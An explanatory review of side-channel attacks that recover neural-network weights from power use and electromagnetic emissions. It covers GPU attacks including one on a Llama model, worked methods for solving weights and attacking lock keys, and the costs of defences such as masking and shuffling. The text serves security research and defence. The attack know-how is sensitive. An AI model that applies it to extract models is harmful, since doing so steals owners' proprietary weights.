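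The BarraCUDA results also depended on help that a thief wouldn't have. The target networks had random weights. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of BarraCUDA's researchers, explain that the attack used the true values of earlier weights when recovering each new one, so a mistake couldn't affect the weights that followed. They simulated this arrangement on the first two layers of EfficientNet, the network BarraCUDA targeted. At a noise level that gave results consistent with BarraCUDA's, the simulated attack recovered the exact values of 85.76% of the weights in the first layer and 76.39% in the second.

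### Kraken and the language model

Kraken gets more information out of each trace than BarraCUDA. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs. BarraCUDA predicts the power use of one thread, while Kraken adds up the predictions for all the threads that use the weight. Kraken can also combine different moments in the same trace, because a filter reuses its weights as it slides across the picture. With three moments combined, recovering one weight took only about 10,000 traces.

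The average was higher. Horvath and colleagues give it as 300,000 traces in one part of their paper and 100,000 in another, and compare this with millions for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights, so the improvement on those weights may be smaller than the comparison suggests. Kraken did, though, run the same type of GPU at a higher clock speed and attack its matrix circuits, which do more work in parallel.

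The attack from a distance targeted the same small Llama 3.2 model whose tokens had shown up in the GPU's emissions, using measurements taken from a metre away through glass. The researchers assumed they knew the first seven weights in each of three first-layer matrices and tried to recover the eighth. That left 5,106 candidates for each target weight. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

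This shows that information about a language model's weights can leak through a window, but that is far from stealing the weights. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical. An attacker who sends text to a language model can't freely choose the numbers that enter the first layer, because the model looks them up in a fixed table. The most plausible target is a public model that a company has adapted with a small set of extra weights, since a thief would need only those extra weights.

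Converting weights to low precision can reveal information about them before an attacker takes any measurements. A common method scales each block of weights so that its largest value maps to the top of the available range. An attacker who knows the method therefore knows that one weight in every block has an extreme value, but not which one.

### One weight, exactly

Fillo and colleagues used a template attack, in which the attacker first takes measurements on a device they control. They recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights and learned the typical power use for each Hamming weight of a product. They then fixed the network's weights, recorded new traces and searched for the weight that best fit them. With 171 traces, the attack recovered the exact value in 99% of attempts. With 263 or more, it always succeeded.

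The true weight was 1.43. The other leading candidates from the first stage of the search included −1.43 and approximately a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of 1.43. They tied for the same reason as 3 and 6 did. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that gives its scale, and a fraction that gives its digits. Negating a number changes only the sign, and halving it changes only the exponent, so all these candidates produce the same fraction bits.

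The weight was the first in the network, so the attacker could choose the number that multiplied it, and no partial sum came before it. The software also carried out each multiplication as a series of simpler steps, so the product could leak at several points. A chip that multiplies in a single hardware step would probably reveal less. Because the practice board was also the target, the experiment doesn't show whether the templates work on another board of the same type.

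### Why whole networks are harder than ciphers

All these attacks either stopped in the early layers or targeted small networks. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues asked what would happen if the attack continued to the last layer of a trained network. In their simulation, the attacker sees the exact, noise-free Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum, so if the attack still fails, better equipment wouldn't help.

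| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | Under 10, for the exact key |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000, for a working copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000, for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

A working copy is one that matches the original's accuracy. For an exact copy of even the eight-layer network, 150,000 traces weren't enough.

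Depth seems to matter much more than size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers, and the attack on it failed near the end. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to recover the second layer approximately, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Computing costs rise too. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost over $5,000 to rent.

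One cause is rounding. The networks calculate with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, but about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the partial sum is 8, the input is 1, and the weight is either 0.5 or its neighbour, 0.5005. The exact sums are 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip stores 8.5 in both cases. The power use is therefore the same, and an attacker can't tell the two weights apart from this trace.

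Later weights are harder to recover because partial sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, and rounding a larger sum is more likely to hide a small difference between weights. For the first weight in a filter, two neighbouring candidates gave the same partial sum for roughly a quarter of the inputs. This rose to about half for the second weight and nearly all for the last weights in a long sum. AES doesn't have this problem because it doesn't round, and its S-box turns a small change in the key into a large change in the result.

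The other cause is that data varies less in deep layers, and correlation analysis needs inputs that vary. If every input in the first example had been 1, the guesses 3 and 5 would both have predicted two 1 bits in every trace, and the attacker could not have told them apart. A classifier turns many different pictures into a few answers, so its activations tend to become more alike with each layer. ReLU also turns many of them into zero. A weight whose input is always zero never affects the sum, so it leaves no sign in the traces.

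An attacker can reduce this problem by sending real photographs instead of random pixels, and by observing each filter at the position in the picture where its inputs vary most. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when the position was fixed and succeeded when the attacker chose it this way.

These findings make tests on random weights hard to interpret. One way of generating random weights made the activations exceed the largest 16-bit number by the fourth layer, while another made them shrink towards zero. In both cases, the attack recovered no correct weights from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, although it got much further in a trained network.

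### Approximate copies

A thief can usually tolerate small errors in the recovered weights, and the network's calculations remove the effects of many of them. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step, rounding made over 80% of the partial sums identical to the originals again after a few more additions. ReLU also removes small errors in negative sums, since it turns every negative sum into zero. Errors in weights whose input is always zero don't affect the copy either.

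This is why 5,000 traces were enough to make a working copy of the eight-layer network, although 150,000 were not enough to make an exact one. The 5,000 figure assumes the chip leaks the Hamming distance. If it leaks the Hamming weight instead, the attacker needs 20,000 traces. In both cases, images altered to fool the copy also fooled the original about as often as images altered using the original's own weights.

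Some errors are large but easy to fix. If a neuron's inputs are never negative, first weights of 3 and −3 give products that differ only in their sign bit. This shifts every predicted measurement by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation, so the attack can't tell the two weights apart. In runs with 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the attack reversed the signs of all the weights for a category in the last layer, so the copy consistently misclassified it. A few labelled pictures were enough to detect and correct the mistake.

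Even a partial attack can save a thief some work, because the thief can keep the early layers, where the recovery succeeded, and retrain the rest. For all three networks, the more layers the attack had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures retraining needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

### Adding realistic noise

When Qaiss and colleagues added a little random noise, copying the eight-layer network took far more traces. A noise level of 4 means a standard deviation equal to the signal from four 1 bits. At that level, a working copy took about 200,000 traces, and at level 8 it took about 400,000. At level 16, even 800,000 weren't enough.

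A noise level of 850 matched BarraCUDA's results, although a 16-bit number has at most sixteen 1 bits. At that level, they attacked a trained EfficientNet and let mistakes carry over from one weight to the next. After 12.24 million traces, they had 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly right and only 1.74% of the second layer's. They conclude that recovering even the first layer takes more than ten million traces.

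This is strong evidence that current correlation analysis can't copy a whole modern network. The language model GPT-3, for comparison, has 96 layers. But the simulation's noise level comes from one earlier experiment, and an attacker who combines measurements as Kraken does would start from a stronger signal. Networks that use integer arithmetic avoid floating-point rounding and may be easier to attack, but the study doesn't settle this. The simulation also leaves out the parameters that some layers use to rescale their activations, which a real attacker would need.

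### Measuring on and off, then solving for the weights

An attacker can also work with much less information from each measurement. Coqueret and colleagues use electromagnetic traces only to tell whether a neuron's ReLU is active. They then calculate the weights from the inputs at which the ReLU switches on or off, as in the attacks that use only queries.

Those attacks look for switching points in the network's answers, where one neuron is hard to separate from another and a pooling layer can hide the switch completely. Coqueret and colleagues cite work by Ito and colleagues showing that neurons which almost never switch require exponentially more queries as a network gets deeper. This weakens the claim that an attacker who sees only the winning category can efficiently recover deep networks. Measuring the neuron directly avoids most of these difficulties.

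The attacker finds one input that activates the neuron and another that leaves it inactive. They test the point halfway between the two, keep the half in which the neuron switches state, and repeat until the interval is tiny. Twenty steps shrink the interval about a millionfold.

Take the neuron with weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −1, and suppose this search finds the switching points (1, 1) and (3, 4). The attacker sets the first weight to 1, calls the other weight a and the bias b, and uses the fact that the sum must be zero at both points:

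1 + a + b = 0

3 + 4a + b = 0

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a = −2/3, and then b = −1/3. These are the true values divided by 3, and the next layer can make up for the missing factor. A neuron with more inputs needs more points, but the calculation is the same.

The attacker still has to find out on which side of the boundary each neuron is active. The traces fall into two clusters, active and inactive, but the attacker doesn't know at first which is which. The clusters mean the same thing for every neuron, so there are only two possibilities for the whole layer. The attacker can detect the wrong choice because the equations for the next layer then don't fit. The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker trains it to reproduce the categories the device returns.

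| Target | Parameters | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected classifier | 1,721,802 | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet | 5,234 | 88.4% |

The fully connected classifier has nearly twice as many parameters as the largest network that query-only attacks had recovered. About 96% of the altered pictures that fooled the copies also fooled the originals. The attacker must know the architecture and be able to choose inputs, but needs no training data or practice device.

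Coqueret and colleagues attacked a microcontroller and checked the on-or-off measurement itself on 12 neurons. They made the chip signal when each ReLU calculation began, though they believe an attacker could recognise those moments in the trace without this signal. Separating one neuron from the rest would be much harder on a GPU.

### The lock's key as an easier target

In the noise-free simulation, recovering an AES key takes far fewer traces than recovering a network's weights, so a thief may do better to attack a lock's key than the weights. A key may have only 16 bytes, encryption involves no rounding, and the correct key unlocks every weight exactly. The following argument rests on the published designs of the locks, not on measurements of locked devices.

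In its first round, AES combines each byte p of the data with a key byte k and looks up Sbox[p ⊕ k]. Horvath and colleagues give the output of this step as a typical target, because it depends on only one key byte and one known byte. Deep-Lock, which encrypts every weight, uses the same formula with a weight in place of the data, but the attacker's position is different:

| | AES, first round | Deep-Lock, while the owner locks | Deep-Lock, while the device unlocks |
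|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Sbox[p ⊕ k] | Sbox[w ⊕ k] | InvSbox[w′] ⊕ k |
| What the attacker knows | p, which changes with each block | Usually nothing until the file is published | w′, from the file |
| Use of each key byte | Again for every block | Once per model | Again at every query, but always with the same w′ |

The calculation that looks like AES runs on the owner's machine, where the attacker normally can't measure it. The customer's device reverses that calculation, starting with an S-box look-up that handles only bytes anyone can calculate from the file. The secret appears in the XOR that follows.

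An XOR separates right and wrong guesses less sharply than an S-box. If the known bytes vary evenly and a guess has d wrong bits out of 8, its predictions correlate at 1 − d/4 with those of the correct key. A guess with one wrong bit reaches 0.75, whereas after an S-box the same error makes the predictions largely unrelated. The weaker separation slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

A bigger obstacle is that each key byte is always paired with the same stored byte. Recording more queries reduces the noise, but the attacker never observes the same key byte with a different known byte. At best, the attacker learns how many 1 bits each unlocked byte has. The byte 0x3A from the earlier example has four, which leaves 70 of the 256 possible values.

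The comparison with AES holds fully only if the lock reuses its key bytes. If an owner skipped the key schedule and repeated a 16-byte key along the file, the smallest Deep-Lock network would combine each key byte with about 21,500 stored bytes. A single query would then give the attacker as many useful measurements as that many separate runs with different data.

Using the key schedule doesn't remove the risk entirely. All the bytes it produces depend on the 16-byte master key, so an attacker can combine partial information about many of them to narrow down that key. How much this helps the attacker depends on how Deep-Lock extends the schedule to cover a whole network.

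Locks that use AES in counter mode are stronger against someone who has only the file, but they are much closer to the classic side-channel target. The attacker knows the counter values that the device encrypts, and the key stays the same. SECNEURON encrypts each skill separately, and unlocking its whole 6.4-gigabyte model takes about 400 million AES blocks, divided among a few keys. Only the last few bytes of the counter change, so the attacker can recover only the matching key bytes directly from the first round and needs later rounds for the rest.

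HPNN's secret signs may be even easier to measure, although HPNN doesn't decrypt anything. The weights are public, so the attacker can calculate a neuron's sum and predict whether the neuron should be active. If the sum is 0.4 but the neuron is inactive, the chip has flipped the sign and the key bit is 1. One clear on-or-off measurement per neuron would be enough, while Li and colleagues needed at least three queries for each key bit. However, that measurement is difficult to get from an accelerator that runs many neurons at once.

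## Countermeasures against side-channel leakage and what they cost

Correlation power analysis relies on predicting the numbers a chip will handle, so masking makes those numbers random. Engineers have used masking in encryption chips for more than twenty years, and since 2020 a few researchers have adapted it to neural networks. Other countermeasures hide the order of the calculations, their timing or the memory addresses they use.

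| Countermeasure | What it hides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The link between a single power or emission measurement and a secret value | Attacks that combine several measurements; the architecture |
| Shuffling | Which calculation the chip is doing at a given moment | Attacks that average over many more traces; the architecture |
| Constant-time execution | Differences in timing that depend on the data | Power use, emissions and the length of each layer |
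| Oblivious memory access | The pattern of memory addresses | Power use, emissions and timing |

### Splitting numbers into random shares

To mask a value x, the chip picks a random number r and works with two shares, r and x − r. Each share looks random by itself, but together they add up to x. The chip calculates with each share separately and adds the results only at the end.

This is easy for a neuron's sum. The neuron with weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −1 gives 3 for the inputs 2 and 1. Suppose the chip splits 2 into 7 and −5, and 1 into 4 and −3. It adds the bias to only one of the shares:

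| | First input | Second input | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shares | 7 | 4 | 3·7 − 2·4 − 1 | 12 |
| Second shares | −5 | −3 | 3·(−5) − 2·(−3) | −9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | | 3 |

The next run uses new random numbers, so an attacker who knows the inputs can't predict the 12 or the −9.

ReLU can't be applied to each share separately. If 3 is split into 12 and −9, the separate ReLUs give 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 3. The correct output depends on the sign of the shares' sum, but if the chip adds them to find the sign, the unmasked sum appears in the circuit and leaks.

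*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) finds the sign of the shares' sum without forming the sum itself. Its chip adds the shares one binary digit at a time, hides each carry with a fresh random bit, and takes the sign from the last carry.

Dubey and colleagues also found that splitting a pixel value x into a random number r and the difference x − r can itself leak information. If r is between 0 and 255, x − r is positive about 78% of the time when x is 200, but only about 20% of the time when x is 50, so the sign reveals information about the pixel. Ciphers avoid this by wrapping around at 256, so that 50 − 200 becomes 106, but ordinary neural networks don't wrap around. Dubey and colleagues used special circuits for the sign that draw nearly the same power whatever its value, but leakage was still detectable after about 40,000 traces.

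### Masked chips for small networks

MaskedNet recognises handwritten digits on an FPGA. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and each weight has only two possible values, so it needs no multipliers. Masking increased the time per picture from 3,192 clock cycles to 7,248 (2.3 times) and the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic units, from 20,296 to 55,508 (2.7 times). The paper's abstract appears to swap the two ratios.

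An attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but failed even after 100,000 with them on. A second-order attack, which uses both shares, still succeeded after about 3,700 traces.

Suppose a chip splits a secret bit into two random bits, called shares, that give the secret when XORed. If the secret is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1. If the secret is 1, one share is 0 and the other is 1. The shares contain one 1 bit on average in either case, so the average power use doesn't reveal the secret. But the number of 1 bits varies between 0 and 2 when the secret is 0 and is always 1 when the secret is 1, and an attacker can measure that difference in variation.

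With masking, the attacker therefore needed about 18 times as many traces, not 500 times. The test board had unusually little noise, though, and noise generally hampers second-order attacks more than simpler ones. Splitting each value into more shares would also help, but add more overhead.

Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, masked a similar digit classifier bit by bit, using XOR throughout. XOR gates can process the shares separately, but every AND gate needs a larger replacement and a fresh random bit. The masked circuit used 5.4 times as many lookup tables as the original, or 4.7 times with a faster adder, and took only 3% longer. The time hardly rose because the chip works on many neurons at once while it waits for the slow masked adder. In the version with the slower adder, the circuitry for this took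 up more than half of the lookup tables.

To test the design, they compared traces of one fixed picture with traces of random pictures. A t-test score above 4.5 means that the two sets differ, so the traces reveal something about the data. Across two million traces, which took a week to record, the score stayed below 4.5 except in the first layer. They attribute that leak to the pixels, not the weights. They tested the slower version over a whole picture, but the faster one over only two short stretches.

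The t-test can miss some leaks, because both sets of pictures pass through the same weights. If a chip multiplies random numbers from 0 to 7 by 2, the products contain 1.5 one-bits on average, compared with 2.125 if it multiplies them by 3. The average power use could then reveal the weight even though it reveals nothing about the input. Masking the inputs alone may not prevent this, but the 2021 design also randomises each product, which should.

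Later designs handle more than two-valued weights. Lee and colleagues describe one from 2023 that splits each value into three shares. A naive version multiplied the chip's energy use by 37.9. Restricting the weights to powers of two, which replaces multiplication with shifting, cut that factor to 5.5, with 64% more area. The restriction hardly affected accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but these are small tasks. Another successor to MaskedNet uses wrap-around arithmetic, as ciphers do. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack using heat to induce leakage later broke this design.

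### Protecting a chip that is already on sale

Masking needs new circuits, so it can't help the owner of an existing accelerator. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, protect models on Google's Edge TPU through training alone. They train several interchangeable versions of each layer with different weights, and pick one per layer at random for every run. A training penalty keeps the versions from becoming too similar.

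The chip can't skip the versions it doesn't need. For convolutional layers, it runs all of them, multiplies the unwanted results by zero and adds everything up, which explains much of the delay:

| Network | Versions per protected layer | Accuracy before and after | Running time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | 96.6%, 97.2% | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Digit classifier | 8 | 96.6%, 96.1% | 5.1 times | 4.3 times |
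| Classifier for small colour photographs | 2 | 72.4%, 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 87.4%, 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

With two versions and 100,000 traces, the t-test score of the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101, still far above 4.5, the threshold that indicates leakage. The first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152. With eight versions that differed more strongly, scores for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, and the first layer's highest score was 42.

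But that last test used only 20,000 traces. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so 100,000 would have more than doubled it. The method clearly reduces leakage, but these results don't show how many traces an attacker would need to recover the weights. An attacker who could tell which version was running might also sort the traces by version and attack each group separately.

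### Shuffling the order of the calculations

An attacker compares the same moment in thousands of traces, assuming the chip always does the same calculation at that moment. If the chip calculates 1,024 neurons in a random order, that assumption is right in only one of every 1,024 runs. The correlation falls by a factor of 1,024, and the number of traces needed rises by the square of that factor, to about a million times as many. If the attacker adds up the measurements from all the possible moments, the sum always includes the right one but also more noise, and the increase is closer to a thousand times.

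The 2021 masked design includes a simple form of shuffling, which processes the neurons in order but starts at a random one. This took only 16 extra lookup tables out of about 8,700. With masking and shuffling together, Dubey and colleagues found no second-order leak in three million traces.

Shuffling also works in software if the shuffle doesn't leak. Earlier programs used a division whose power consumption revealed the new order, so an attacker could put the pieces of each trace back in sequence. Puškáč and colleagues replaced the division and masked the random choices. On a microcontroller, their program took 4% to 10% longer than unprotected code. An attack that had needed a few hundred traces failed with 50,000, though it still found the sign of the weight. The number of neurons in each layer also remained visible. Their test network had layers of only 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and larger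 layers should give better protection because they allow more orders.

Kurian and colleagues object that shuffling assumes a chip that does one calculation at a time, whereas GPUs and TPUs do many in parallel. Lee and colleagues describe an accelerator that also randomises which of its parallel units does each multiplication, so the objection applies more to existing chips than to new ones.

*MACPruning* (2025) proposes a lower-overhead defence that randomly skips unimportant calculations. But in *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted in a network protected this way.

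### Constant timing and hidden addresses

Constant-time code runs the same sequence of steps in the same time, whatever the data. It stops attacks on chips that skip multiplications by zero or slow down for extremely small numbers, but the chip loses the time those shortcuts would have saved. Many accelerators already work this way because their dedicated circuits finish each operation in a fixed number of cycles. Lee and colleagues conclude that timing then reveals only coarse information, such as how long a layer takes. This can still help an attacker work out the architecture.

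Oblivious RAM hides which addresses the chip reads and writes, which memory encryption leaves visible. It continually moves data around so that the visible addresses are independent of what the program is doing. Each access then turns into at least log N accesses on average, where N is the number of stored items, or about 20 for a million items.

Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, consider this impractical for neural networks, which spend much of their time on memory accesses. They instead shuffle the addresses used around the boundary between two layers and add dummy reads and writes there, so an observer can't see exactly where a layer ends. On four small image classifiers, this increased memory accesses by an average of 4.5% to 39%, depending on how many addresses they shuffled. An attacker could narrow each undefended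 network to at most eight possible architectures, and the defence increased that number by many orders of magnitude.

They say the method scales easily because larger networks don't need proportionally more accesses. But they shuffled at most 512 addresses per boundary, and a large language model's matrices have tens of millions of weights. An attacker could resolve an uncertainty of a few hundred by rounding to the nearest common layer size, so hiding a large layer would probably take much more shuffling.

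### Could a language model afford it?

None of these designs runs a language model, so any estimate of their overhead on one is rough. The 2021 digit classifier has about 2.8 million one-bit weights, and its slower masked adder uses 60 fresh random bits per addition. A language model with 8 billion parameters does about 8 billion additions per token. At the same rate, it would need about 60 gigabytes of random data per token for the additions alone.

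Splitting values by subtraction needs far fewer random numbers, because one random number per activation serves all the weights that multiply it. It would roughly double the work of the matrix multiplications. But language models usually calculate with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are 0.5 apart just below 1,000. If a chip masks 0.3 with r = 1,000, it must round −999.7 to −999.5, and the shares then add up to 0.5. A masked model would therefore need a different number format and secure versions of all its nonlinear steps. Lee and colleagues warn that converting between the two kinds of masking at every layer could take too much computation to be practical in large networks.

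According to Lee and colleagues, existing defences typically need about twice the area and power, or more, to run at the same speed. That is a large overhead compared with confidential GPUs, which lose only a few per cent of their throughput when the software is well adapted. The method for the Edge TPU needs no new hardware but slows training. For the digit classifier with eight versions, each pass over the data took 30 times as long. This slowdown is trivial for a digit classifier but not for models such as GPT-4, which cost over $100 million to train according to an estimate cited by Mohammadi and colleagues.

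### Protecting only the most valuable secrets

Large models also have some natural protection. Lee and colleagues point out that an accelerator's parallel units make one another's signals harder to distinguish, and that a network has far more secret values than a cipher. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, even 200,000 noise-free traces weren't enough to copy a 21-layer network. For an attacker who wants every weight of a large model, these properties are probably a bigger obstacle than any countermeasure tested so far.

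It helps less when the attacker needs only a few secrets. The weights a company adds to a public model may be a tiny fraction of the total, and a lock's key may be only 16 bytes long. An attacker can also keep measuring for as long as the model is in use. Dubey and colleagues note that encryption systems often replace their keys, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect for each key, whereas a network's weights stay the same.

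They also argue that masking a small network needs to withstand only a few million traces, since query-only attacks can recover such a network with about as many queries. This is reasonable for a digit classifier that returns exact scores, but it doesn't justify a low standard for a key that protects a whole language model, because nobody can recover such a model from queries in this way.

An owner could therefore protect the key much more heavily than the rest of the model. If a lock uses AES in counter mode, the chipmaker can mask the decryption circuit, a small part of the chip, and leave the network's arithmetic unmasked. An attacker who recovers a few weights from that arithmetic still can't use them to work out the key.

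Masking only the unlocking step wouldn't protect every lock. Deep-Lock unlocks its weights with an XOR, which is easy to mask, but an attacker who later recovers a weight also learns the part of the key that unlocked it. HPNN uses its key inside the neurons, so the chip would have to mask the arithmetic of every locked neuron.

There is little public evidence that commercial AI chips include such protection. Mohammadi and colleagues say that designers have historically put performance ahead of resistance to side channels, and Kurian and colleagues developed their method because existing defences don't fit the Edge TPU. None of these studies identifies a commercial AI accelerator that masks or shuffles neural-network calculations, though manufacturers may use undisclosed countermeasures. The measures NVIDIA has described publicly, such as disabling performance counters in protected mode, are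 simpler.
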